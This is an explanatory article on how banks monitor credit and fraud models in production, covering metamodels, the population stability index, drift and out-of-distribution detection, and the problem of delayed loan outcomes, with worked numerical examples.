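# Metamodels: AI systems that monitor a bank's other AI models

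## What is a metamodel, and why would a bank want one?

A metamodel is a model that predicts whether another model already in use, called the base model, is working properly. It bases this prediction on the base model's inputs, outputs or internal signals. In a bank, the base model might be a credit score, a fraud detector or a chatbot. Metamodels are part of the bank's monitoring layer, which is everything that checks the base models in production, from plain statistical tests to large language models (LLMs) that grade the output of other AI systems.

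Two other meanings of "metamodel" cause confusion. Engineers use the word for a simple formula that approximates a slow simulation. For example, they run a crash simulation a few hundred times, fit a formula to the results, and then use the formula in place of the simulation. In machine learning, it can also mean the model in an ensemble that combines the other models' predictions into one. Both kinds produce an answer that people use, such as the stress on a car door or a final prediction. A monitoring metamodel instead estimates how likely the base model's answer is to be right.

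Suppose a bank's credit model scores 10,000 loan applications a month by predicting whether each applicant will default within twelve months. Before launch, the bank tested the model on old loans whose outcomes it knew. The model did well, and a committee approved it.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

That test covered past borrowers in a past economy. Suppose the bank then starts advertising in a phone app, and the typical applicant is now 26 years old where before it was 41. This is data drift, a change in the distribution of the model's inputs. Or suppose the applicants look the same as ever but interest rates go up, and an income and debt level that used to carry a 4% risk of default now carries 7%. That is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, write both as changes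 in probabilities. With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, the inputs have drifted when P(X) differs between the old data and the new, and the concept has drifted when P(Y | X) does. (Usage wobbles. Leest and colleagues count concept drift as one kind of data drift, while Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, keep the two terms apart, which is clearer.)

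Data drift may do no harm, for example if the model handles 26-year-olds as well as it handles 41-year-olds. Concept drift usually does harm, even though the application forms look no different. Leest and colleagues point out that it is hard to catch because the change is in something the bank cannot yet observe.

Problems can also come from a single unusual input or from a fault in the systems that supply the model's data. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those engineers used to build the model, such as an applicant with a salary in a foreign currency. A data fault occurs when, for example, an upstream system starts sending monthly income in the field for annual income. The credit model will return a score in both cases. Ordinary software monitoring tracks response times and error rates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026), a review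 of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that a system can look healthy on all of these measures while its predictions get worse.

The bank can check a model's predictions against outcomes, but only after a wait called the label delay. An application scored on 1 January has no final outcome until the next 1 January, and the bank scores about 120,000 more in the meantime. Early defaults give some warning, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

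### How a metamodel works

*Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the two-model scheme. The base model is a function F that turns an input x into a list of probabilities ŷ = F(x), one for each possible answer. The metamodel G takes whatever information about F is available and returns a confidence score z. This can be any score that tends to be lower when the base model is wrong, even if it isn't a probability. Someone can then set a threshold and send the cases that score below it elsewhere.

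Training G requires a record of the base model's successes and failures. For the credit model, the bank might take 10,000 finished loans that it had kept out of the base model's training, mark each of the base model's predictions right or wrong, and train G to predict the mark. The loans need to be kept out because a model's accuracy on its training data overstates its accuracy on new data. Chen and colleagues, who worked with a standard collection of small photographs, used 30,000 images to train the base model, 10,000 for the metamodel, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final test.

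A blackbox metamodel uses only the base model's output probabilities, while a whitebox metamodel also uses intermediate results from inside the base model, such as those from the successive layers of a neural network. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor may be able to use only the blackbox type.

To compare the two, the team measured the chance that a randomly picked correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUC; 0.5 is no better than chance). On clean data, the best metamodels did no better than the base model's own top probability, with both reaching 0.91. Then the team put wrong labels on 30% of the training examples. The base model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%, and the AUC of its own confidence fell to 0.74. The best blackbox metamodel reached 0.80 and the best whitebox one 0.88. With images from unfamiliar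 categories mixed in, the corresponding AUCs were 0.72, 0.77 and 0.84. So the metamodels helped when the base model's own confidence had become a poor guide. These results come from photographs, and a bank would have to test whether its loan records are closer to the clean case or the noisy one.

A metamodel can be very simple. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes one that amounts to a lookup table: sort the base model's past predictions into bins by confidence, record how often the predictions in each bin were right, and look up each new prediction in its bin. Some invented figures show how this would go for the credit model. On the old loans, 70% of predictions fell in the top bin, where 96% were right; 20% fell in the middle bin, where 88% were right; and 10% fell in the bottom bin, where 70% were right. Overall accuracy was

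0.70 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 91.8%.

This month the model's confidence is lower, and the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The same sum now gives an estimate of 88.4%, about a year before the bank could check it against outcomes.

The hit rates are old, so the estimate can be wrong. If concept drift lowers the top bin's accuracy from 96% to 90% but the confidences don't change, the table still gives an overall accuracy of 91.8%, when the true figure is 87.6%.

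### From performance predictors to "AI monitoring AI"

Researchers around 2020 mostly called these tools performance predictors. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues, 2019) describes one for people without machine-learning expertise who apply a ready-made model to new data and cannot tell whether to trust its predictions. In a fuller version, *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020), engineers write code that specifies the typical errors and shifts they expect, and the predictor learns from those examples to raise an alarm when the model's performance drops. In the paper's experiments, it predicted performance reliably in most cases.

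The Spanish bank BBVA has implemented the method in an open-source library. The software corrupts a labelled dataset in many ways, each time recording the spread of the base model's outputs and the model's true performance. It then fits a regression that estimates performance from the outputs alone, and applies it to live data that have no labels yet. According to BBVA's documentation, the method misses some drops in performance, and works well when the user knows in advance what kind of shift to expect. This is a problem for lenders, because the worst shifts tend to be the ones nobody anticipated. However, the 2020 paper reported that its method beat several others on errors that had not been specified in advance.

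Few companies adopted these tools at first. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2020) wrote that this was because people did not trust the predictions. They proposed a third model, a "meta-meta-model", to estimate how far off the metamodel's accuracy figure might be. In tests on fifteen public datasets, including Lending Club loans and credit card defaults, its error ranges outperformed every baseline. However, the drift in those tests was simulated, and a bank that uses this method has one more model to check.

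The trade press has since taken up the idea. InformationWeek's *How to Monitor AI with AI* quotes Cache Merrill, founder of the software company Zibtek, on "meta-models" that detect anomalies, biases or potential failures before they become critical. This is a much bigger claim than estimating accuracy, but the article offers no measurements and relies mostly on people who sell AI software. Merrill does warn against relying on such tools at the expense of human judgment.

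### Tests, metamodels and LLM judges

Much of a monitoring layer works without a metamodel. The layer's detectors fall into three broad kinds, which differ in the data they use and in how they can respond to a problem.

| Component | Inputs | Outputs | Internal signals | Later outcomes | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, once they arrive | Reports |
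| Learned metamodel | Yes | Yes | Only the whitebox type | Needs them for training | Reports, or holds a single case for review |
| LLM judge | The user's request | The reply | Logged reasoning and tool use | Rarely | Reports, or blocks a reply |

A statistical test compares live data with reference data from a period when the base model worked. Credit teams often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved from its reference. Such tests need little computing power and anyone can recompute them, but they cannot show why the data changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a retail website where visits from younger users suddenly drop. The cause might be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, a competitor's sale that has changed how younger people shop, or a broken data feed. The test result is the same in all three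 cases, but the right response is to wait in the first, retrain the model in the second and repair the feed in the third.

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or checks the output of another AI system. Banks need something like this for chatbots because a free-text reply has no single number to compare with a reference. In the review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, LLM judges mostly read pairs of requests and replies, or logs of the steps an AI agent took. They were the only kind of detector in the review's sources that read a model's written-out reasoning.

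A component's ability to block anything depends largely on whether it assesses batches or single cases. A PSI for March describes 10,000 applications together, so there is no particular loan to stop. A metamodel that scores each application can hold one back and pass it to a loan officer. This was part of the original motive, as Chen and colleagues wanted a system to hand over to a human expert or a fallback when its prediction was probably wrong. An LLM judge that sits between the chatbot and the customer can stop a bad reply before anyone reads it. According to Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, software does this kind of blocking without human involvement, mostly in generative AI systems. People still do much of the work of setting up the monitors and finding out what went wrong.

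### Where the monitor sits in a bank

Banks already list, test, approve and monitor their models under a system called model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other US agencies in April 2026, describes model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which may come from decisions based on a model's output. One of its central ideas is effective challenge, which means critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to have it changed. A metamodel can give these reviewers evidence, but it cannot replace them, because someone with standing in the bank still has to persuade people such as the head of lending to act on that evidence.

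Banks divide the work among "three lines of defence". The *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, define these lines by their responsibilities. The business line owns the risk it takes on. The risk management function, together with compliance, measures and monitors that risk independently of the business. Internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangement works. In the running example, the lending department owns the credit model, the risk function reviews it, and the auditors assess the quality of that review, generally without repeating it.

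The lending department could use a metamodel as a daily tool, or the risk function could use it as an independent check. The choice matters because a team that builds both the credit model and its monitor can make the same mistaken assumption in both.

### The case from scale, and the simpler alternative

The usual argument for automated monitoring is that banks have too much to check by hand. DBS's *CIO statement* for 2025 reports that the Singapore bank has over 2,000 AI models across more than 430 uses. Even for the credit model alone, if a loan officer needed ten minutes to recheck each of its 10,000 monthly decisions, the work would take about 1,670 hours a month, or eleven people full time, and the bank would lose most of the reason for having a model.

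A bank therefore cannot check every decision, but it can review every model. At one week per model per year, 2,000 models would keep between forty and fifty people busy, which a large bank can afford. Between reviews, software can run fixed statistical tests, such as a PSI calculation, every month at almost no cost. Scale is a reason to automate monitoring, but it does not by itself show that a bank needs a second learned model.

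Periodic human review with fixed tests has other advantages. A reviewer can explain the result to a board, and the tests need no training data and do not go stale the way a learned monitor can. The Federal Reserve guidance leaves room for such review, since it ties the frequency and scope of monitoring to the nature and importance of the model. There is also little evidence that more elaborate monitors do better in practice. Of the 78 sources in which Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues found a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live production.

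For a small model with quick outcomes, the simple arrangement is probably enough. The credit model is harder to monitor because it handles many applications and their outcomes arrive late. A fault that appears the day after a quarterly review can affect 30,000 applications before the next one. A monthly PSI test cuts that to about 10,000 if the fault shows up as data drift, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model has lost. A metamodel can estimate that loss. It can also rank the month's applications so that a loan officer rechecks the 200 most doubtful ones instead of a random 200.

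## How does a monitor notice data the model was not built for?

Unfamiliar data can reach a credit model in two ways. The whole population of applicants can shift even though no single application looks strange, as when the phone adverts brought in younger customers. Or one very odd application can arrive in an otherwise ordinary month and barely change the averages. A bank needs tests that compare thousands of applications at once to detect shifts in the population, and detectors that score each application separately to find odd single cases.

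### The population stability index

To check for a shifted population with the PSI, an analyst sorts the reference data into bands, often bands of the credit score, and records the share of applicants in each. The analyst then sorts the live data into the same bands and adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a band has grown and negative when it has shrunk, so every change adds to the total, and gains in one band cannot cancel losses in another. Suppose four score bands each held 25% of the reference applicants and now hold 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

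| Score band | Reference share | Live share | Difference | ln(live / reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Upper middle | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | +0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | +0.10 | +0.336 | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.105 |

Almost half of the total comes from the lowest band, so an analyst would look there first. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends reporting a breakdown by category whenever a test finds drift. The total alone doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A high score means a low risk of default, so these applicants look safer than the old ones. If the shares had moved the other way, to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the PSI would still be 0.105.

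Analysts can compute a PSI for each of the model's inputs as well as for the score, because a large change in a bank's customers can leave the scores almost unchanged. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, simulated a lender with 10,000 customers and ten attributes per customer. In one run they raised the share of customers with no recent credit enquiries from 30% to 40%, which lowers risk, and the share with one credit card at another provider from 30% to 50%, which increases it. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The average probability of default moved only from 9.92% to 9.69%, and the PSI across the model's risk groups was 0.019. The PSI was 0.095 for credit enquiries and 0.205 for credit cards at other providers.

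The PSI becomes infinite when a band is empty in one dataset but not in the other. In the same simulation, this happened to outstanding balance, an attribute that had not changed, because the reference data contained nobody with a very large balance and the live data contained a few such people. Analysts can merge small bands until none is empty, or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ba recommends. This relative of the PSI compares each set of shares with the average of the two, so it stays finite.

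### Why 0.1 and 0.25 are only conventions

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and a PSI above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. The PSI of 0.105 in the example above is just inside the middle range. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis used them in an example and did not link them to a statistical test or to the sample size.

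Sample size matters because shares wobble by chance. Two samples from exactly the same population will differ a little, so the PSI will be above zero even when nothing has changed. Ba credits Yurdakul and Naranjo with working out how far above. Take n reference records, m live records and r bands. If the population has not changed, the quantity

nm / (n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for how far counts stray from their expected values by chance. With four bands, it goes above 7.8 only 5% of the time. For 100 reference records and 100 live ones, the example gives 50 × 0.105 = 5.25, which could easily be chance. For 10,000 of each, it gives 5,000 × 0.105 = 525, which could not.

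More bands also push the index up. When nothing has changed, its average value is about (r − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), for r bands and samples of n and m records. With ten bands and 200 records in each sample, that comes to 0.09, almost enough to trigger a closer look. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, simulated 10,000 pairs of samples with ten bands and 500 records a side, and found an average PSI of 0.0183, against a predicted 0.0180. Because of this inflation, the PSI raised alarms almost constantly in batches of fewer than roughly 200 records in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a comparison of five drift detectors under continuous monitoring.

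The problem is worst in small portfolios, and some corporate loan portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI would cross 0.25, the threshold for building a new model, when the population had not changed. With 50 borrowers, this happened in 2.3% of runs using five bands and 23.6% using ten. They then simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten bands, the PSI crossed 0.25 in 55% of runs for a portfolio of 50 borrowers and 0.03% for one of 500.

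They treat the low figure for the larger portfolio as a failure to detect the shift. That criticism seems a little unfair, because with 500 borrowers the index measures the shift fairly accurately, and 0.1 is less than 0.25. Whether a bank should rebuild its model over a shift of 0.1 is a business question that a bigger sample won't settle.

Replacing the fixed cut-offs with the chi-square rule helps with small portfolios but causes the opposite problem with large ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size in which 50.5% are men. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 700 tries. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. For the credit model, with ten bands and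 10,000 applications in each sample, the chi-square rule would raise an alarm at a PSI of about 0.0034, which is a thirtieth of the customary figure and would be exceeded in almost any real month.

Large lenders cannot safely wait for a PSI of 0.1. In another simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, six attributes each changed by about five percentage points, four of them towards higher risk. The average probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, or about 75 extra defaults per 10,000 customers, yet none of the six attributes had a PSI above 0.03. The only attribute to cross the cut-off was again the outstanding balance, which had not changed but had an empty band.

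Potgieter and colleagues propose testing instead whether the population has changed by more than the bank can tolerate. The bank picks a tolerance δ, the most that any band's share may move, and the test returns green, amber or red. This is sensible, and it connects to money more directly than the PSI does. For example, if the default rates in four bands are 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%, and no share moves by more than five percentage points, the portfolio's average default rate cannot move by more than 0.05 × (10% + 5% + 3% + 2%) = 1 percentage point.

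However, their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 customers in twenty equal bands of 500, the boundary for red is a shift of about 31 customers per band. That is a PSI of only about 0.004, and a lender would be very unlikely to rebuild a model over it. A large bank would probably do better to base δ on the loss it can accept.

A test can also miss a real shift when samples are small. Karasan and Hekimoğlu shifted a variable with a bell-shaped distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation and measured how often the calibrated PSI test detected the change. It detected 32% of the shifts with 200 records in each sample and 96% with 1,000. They advise having at least 400 records in the smaller sample and at least five expected in every band, and they describe ten to twenty bands as typical. They used simulated data and say the methods still need to be checked on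 real default histories. As a rule of thumb, Ba suggests disregarding a month without an alarm unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest shift that matters.

### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

Checking attributes one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose half of the reference applicants were under 30 and half were self-employed, and the two attributes were unrelated, so 25% of applicants were both. This month 45% are both, 45% are neither, and 5% are in each of the other two groups. Half of the applicants are still under 30 and half are still self-employed, so the PSI for each attribute is zero, even though the share of young self-employed applicants has nearly doubled.

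A domain classifier can pick this up. It is a model that learns to tell reference data from live data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every reference record 0 and every live record 1.
2. Split each group in half, and train the classifier on one half of each.
3. Have the classifier guess the labels of the records it has not seen.
4. Check whether it does better than a coin toss.

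If nothing has changed, the classifier has nothing to learn and gets about 50% right. On 10,000 unseen records, split evenly between reference and live, its accuracy would then fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. In the self-employment example, a good classifier would guess "live" for anyone who is both young and self-employed or neither, and "reference" for everyone else. It would label 90% of live records and 50% of reference records correctly, or 70% overall, which is far outside that range.

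The metamodels described earlier learn from finished loans. A domain classifier needs no loan outcomes, only labels marking each record as old or new, so a bank can run it in the first month. It can show that the applicants have changed, but not whether the credit model's predictions have become less accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues compared this method with several others on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They altered the live images in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, removing examples of one category, or making tiny changes designed to fool the base model. The changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the images, and each method received between 10 and 10,000 live images. The table shows how often three of the methods detected the change.

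| What the test compares | 100 live images | 1,000 live images | 10,000 live images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The raw inputs, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Old and new records, using a domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was also one of the easiest to run. It applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the base model's output probabilities, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. A bank that stores its model's outputs could start doing this right away. However, a credit model has one output where these image models had ten, so there is less to test, and the simulation with the offsetting attributes shows what the test can miss. The domain classifier did poorly with few images because it needed half of them for training.

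Even the best method missed about a fifth of the changes when given 10,000 images. It did worse when only one image in ten was altered, detecting 54% of the changes from 1,000 images and 66% from 10,000. The equivalent for a lender is a new type of customer who makes up a tenth of applications, which is probably more common than a complete change of clientele.

The domain classifier was more useful for finding out what had changed. It scores each record on how "new" it looks, so an analyst can read the 50 newest-looking applications. If 45 of them came through the same phone campaign, that campaign is probably the source of the change.

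*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) re-ran three of this study's tests on the inputs, and its detection rates differed from the original ones by three to five percentage points on average. Of the types of change it tested, those calculated to fool the base model were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 colour photographs, two versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected none of these changes, and a test that compares all the inputs jointly detected 7%. In the original study, the test on the base model's outputs had detected 83% of such changes across the two collections. The difference makes sense, since this kind of attack hardly alters the image but does alter the prediction.

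All of these results come from images, but lenders mostly work with tables of numbers. On simulated numerical data, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was good enough when the averages of the features had changed. A classifier trained with advance information about the drift did not do significantly better. This suggests starting with the simple test and adding a classifier to look for changes in combinations of features, such as being young and self-employed.

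For tabular data, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes training the classifier on explanations of the base model's predictions instead of on the inputs. For a credit model, an explanation might record that an applicant's income raised the score by 12 points and their debts lowered it by 30. The advantage is that a change in an input the credit model ignores does not affect the explanations, so it causes no alarm.

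### Finding a single odd application

*Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) lists several detectors that can decide whether a single application is out of distribution, which none of the tests above can do. It presents them as ways to clean the data before building a model, but the same calculations work on a live application if it is compared with the reference data.

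The simplest checks test one input at a time. Suppose the middle half of applicants earn between €2,500 and €4,500 a month, a range of €2,000. A common rule flags any value more than 1.5 times that range beyond either end, which here means any income above €7,500. This catches an annual salary of €42,000 entered in the monthly field, but not unusual combinations of ordinary values.

**Distance-based detectors** measure how far an application is from the average one. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the inputs normally move together. For two inputs, the analyst first converts each to a number of standard deviations from its average, z₁ and z₂. If their correlation is ρ, the squared distance is

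d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose income and requested loan size have a correlation of 0.8, since people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both has d² = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4. An applicant whose income is two standard deviations *below* average but who asks for an equally large loan has d² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40. If both inputs follow bell curves, only 1% of applicants exceed 9.2, so the detector flags the poorer applicant but not the richer one. With dozens of inputs, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest first compressing them into a few combinations that capture most of the variation.

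A single average is a bad reference point if the bank has several distinct types of customer. Salaried employees may form a tight cluster, while business owners are spread over a wide range of incomes and debts. **Density-based detectors** therefore compare each application with its neighbours. The local outlier factor, for instance, finds the 20 or so most similar reference applications and measures how far away they are, then measures how far those 20 are from their own neighbours. Leaving aside a smoothing step, an application that is three units from its neighbours, when they are one unit from theirs, gets a factor of about 3. A business owner who is three units from other business owners, when they are also three units from their neighbours, gets a factor of about 1 and passes.

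**Isolation-based detectors** measure how easily a record can be separated from the rest, rather than its distance from them. An isolation forest picks an input at random, splits the data at a random value of that input, and repeats this until every record is alone. It does this many times and averages the number of cuts each record needed, which is lower for unusual records. If one applicant has an income of €40,000 a month and everyone else earns between €2,000 and €5,000, a random cut between €2,000 and €40,000 has a 92% chance of separating that applicant from all the others. Someone with a more typical income would need many more cuts. According to Sudjianto and Zhang, the method is particularly effective when there are many inputs.

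Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an application is flagged. If the bank sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1% of reference applications, it should expect to flag about 100 of its 10,000 applications in a month when nothing is wrong.

If people from an unfamiliar group fill in the form exactly as familiar applicants do, no threshold or other calculation on the form can tell the two groups apart. If the groups partly overlap, a detector can at best reliably flag the forms that only the unfamiliar group would submit. Detectors learn only from familiar data, and new data can differ from it in endless ways, so a detector that catches one kind of unfamiliar data may miss another. Any guarantee that a detector will work therefore has to rest on some assumption about what the unfamiliar data will look like.

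The evidence is also skewed towards images. Leest and colleagues point out that researchers have traditionally studied out-of-distribution detection in computer vision, where the aim is to flag a picture of something the model has never seen. A lender can run its own test fairly easily by taking 1,000 ordinary applications that the detector has not seen, multiplying the income by twelve in 50 of them, changing the currency in another 50, and counting how many of those 100 the detector flags at the chosen threshold. The result applies only to those two faults, but it is more informative than a vendor's accuracy figure for photographs.

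### Broken feeds, rare customers and fraud

As with a shift in the population, the right response to a flagged application depends on the cause.

A broken data feed tends to damage many records in the same way. Simple rules, such as one against negative credit scores, catch much of this damage. Naveed and colleagues mention TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that learns the expected format of the data and looks for departures from it. Population tests can miss a fault that affects only some records. Suppose one of several feeds starts sending annual incomes instead of monthly ones, and this affects 300 of 10,000 applications, spread evenly over ten equal income bands. All 300 move to the top band, whose share rises to 12.7%, while the other bands fall to 9.7%. The PSI is only 0.007, so nobody investigates, and the credit model scores 300 people on twelve times their real income. A detector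 that checks single applications is much more likely to catch the fault. Once the engineers have repaired the feed, the bank can score those people again.

A rare but genuine customer needs different treatment. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of people with very high incomes, whose data are unusual but correct. They advise looking at each outlier in context before deciding how to handle it. A doctor who has just moved to the country, with a high salary and no credit history, might be an excellent borrower. The credit model's score for the doctor is doubtful because its training data included few such people, which is a reason to send the case to a loan officer rather than turn the doctor down.

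Fraud is the hardest of these cases because a competent fraudster tries to look normal. Someone who knows roughly what income and debts lead to approval will enter those figures, and the application will fall in the most crowded part of the data, where distance, density and isolation detectors all rate it as ordinary. Rabanser and colleagues say they do not offer their tests as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many of the tests reduce each record to a short summary, and an attacker can change the record without changing the summary.

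However, organised fraud can be visible when applications are examined as a group. If a ring submits 200 applications with the same employer and almost the same income, each one has many close neighbours, and a density-based detector may pass them all. A domain classifier might still pick out the cluster, since nothing like it appears in the reference data. The bank would need a fraud investigator to find out whether the applications came from a criminal ring or from real employees of, for example, a new factory.

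### When changed data do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues found an example of harmless drift in the collection of handwritten digits. Its official split into training and test images is supposed to be random, but their tests detected a shift between the two. Many of the most suspicious images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was about 3 in 10 billion, yet it had no practical effect on the base model. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The tests correctly detected a change, but the classifier's accuracy held up.

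Drift can even improve a model's accuracy. Suppose the credit model's error rates in the four score bands from the PSI example are 20%, 12%, 6% and 2%, from the lowest band to the highest. With 25% of applicants in each band, the overall error rate is 10%. With the new shares it is

0.15 × 20% + 0.20 × 12% + 0.30 × 6% + 0.35 × 2% = 7.9%.

The model has become more accurate, but the PSI of 0.105 is still high enough to warrant a closer look. If the shares had moved in the opposite direction, the PSI would have been the same, but the error rate would have risen to 12.1%.

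It would therefore be a mistake to treat every alarm as a reason to retrain the model, but some automatic detectors come close to doing so. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors that track the base model's errors as outcomes arrive. The researchers first tried to tune each detector to raise no false alarms on stable data, but failed for two of them. They then gave the tuned detectors a stream in which the inputs changed but the relation between inputs and outcomes did not. All of them raised an alarm, which for this kind of detector implies that the model needs retraining.

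A more direct check is to measure the base model's accuracy on the records that seem least like the training data. Rabanser and colleagues did this with the images that the domain classifier was most confident were new, after obtaining the correct answers for them. This separated harmful shifts from harmless ones, and it required correct answers for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. A fraud team could do something similar by investigating the 100 strangest transactions each week. A lender can't, because of the label delay, so it has to estimate the model's accuracy another way.

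Concept drift can do the reverse, making predictions worse while the PSI of every input stays near zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers in arrears will pay. The model can look stable while inflation leaves those customers less able to pay.

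## How can a monitor tell that a model has got worse before outcomes are known?

Until borrowers have repaid or defaulted, a bank can only estimate its credit model's accuracy. The available methods are fairly accurate when the mix of applicants changes, but they fail when the same kinds of applicants become riskier, as in a recession.

### The wait for outcomes

*PaMIR* (2026), an open benchmark built from public credit-default datasets, measures label delay, the wait for a loan's outcome, in cases rather than days. If the bank makes L more loans while it waits for the outcome of one, then after N loans it knows the outcomes of the first N − L. Suppose the credit model approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants each month and the wait is twelve months. L is then 72,000. Fifteen months after launch, the bank has made 90,000 loans and knows the outcomes of the first 18,000.

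If a bank makes 6,000 loans a month and 4% default, each month's loans should produce about 240 defaults, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 30. A rise in the default rate to 5% would add 60, so one month of finished loans is enough to reveal the change, but the bank sees it a year late. By then, as Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal of the lending-technology company Think360.ai point out in the Hindustan Times, the bank may have issued an entire vintage of loans (all those made in one period) using a model that has stopped working.

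Fraud labels arrive within 30 to 180 days, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), while loan defaults can take years to appear. Even a short delay can disable a monitor that depends on outcomes. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in mental-health data over 20 time steps, with an alarm set to go off when the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5%. When outcomes arrived immediately, the alarm went off soon after the model began to deteriorate. With a one-month delay, equal to 18 steps, it never went off, largely because only the outcomes from the first couple of steps could arrive before the simulation ended. Tests on the inputs were not an adequate substitute, because they raised occasional alarms even before the drift began, and their alarms bore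 no relation to how far the data had drifted.

### Applicants the bank turned down

The bank never gets an outcome for the 4,000 applicants it declines each month. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a paper on how models bias their own data, calls this the selective label problem. Fraud models have it too, because a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

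However long the bank waits, its records leave a large gap in what it knows about the model's accuracy, because they don't show which declined applicants would have defaulted. Suppose 240 of the 6,000 approved borrowers default, so the model was right to approve the other 5,760. A refusal was right if the applicant would have defaulted. The model therefore made the right decision for 57.6% of all 10,000 applicants if none of the 4,000 declined applicants would have defaulted, and for 97.6% if all of them would have.

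Selection can also make a model look better than it is. If the bank becomes stricter and approves only 4,500 applicants a month, the default rate among its borrowers might fall from 4% to 3%. The rate would fall because the bank had stopped lending to the riskiest quarter of the applicants it used to approve, even though the model ranked applicants no better than before. A monitoring report should therefore show the approval rate next to the default rate.

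Methods that estimate accuracy learn from finished loans, so their results apply, strictly speaking, only to applicants like those the bank approved.

### Adding up the model's own probabilities

The simplest estimate uses the probabilities that the model already produces. They need to be calibrated, meaning that of all the borrowers with a predicted risk of 5%, about 5% really do default. The analyst then works as follows:

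1. Take finished loans from the reference period and fit a correction that turns the model's scores into probabilities that match the observed default rates.
2. Apply the correction to this month's loans.
3. For each loan, work out the chance that the model's prediction is right. With p for the corrected probability of default, this is 1 − p if the model predicts repayment and p if it predicts default.
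4. Average these chances.

Suppose the bank has approved three groups of 1,000 borrowers, with predicted default rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. It should expect 20 + 50 + 200 = 270 defaults. Each approval is a prediction of repayment, so the estimated accuracy is 2,730 / 3,000 = 91%. The bank can estimate other measures from the same probabilities. If it flags the riskiest group for closer attention, it should expect to catch 200 of the 270 defaults, or 74%.

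*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence intervals for estimates of this kind. In the example, if borrowers default independently of one another, the total should fall between about 240 and 300 in 95% of cases. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, simple averaging often beat more complex methods, although the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the case.

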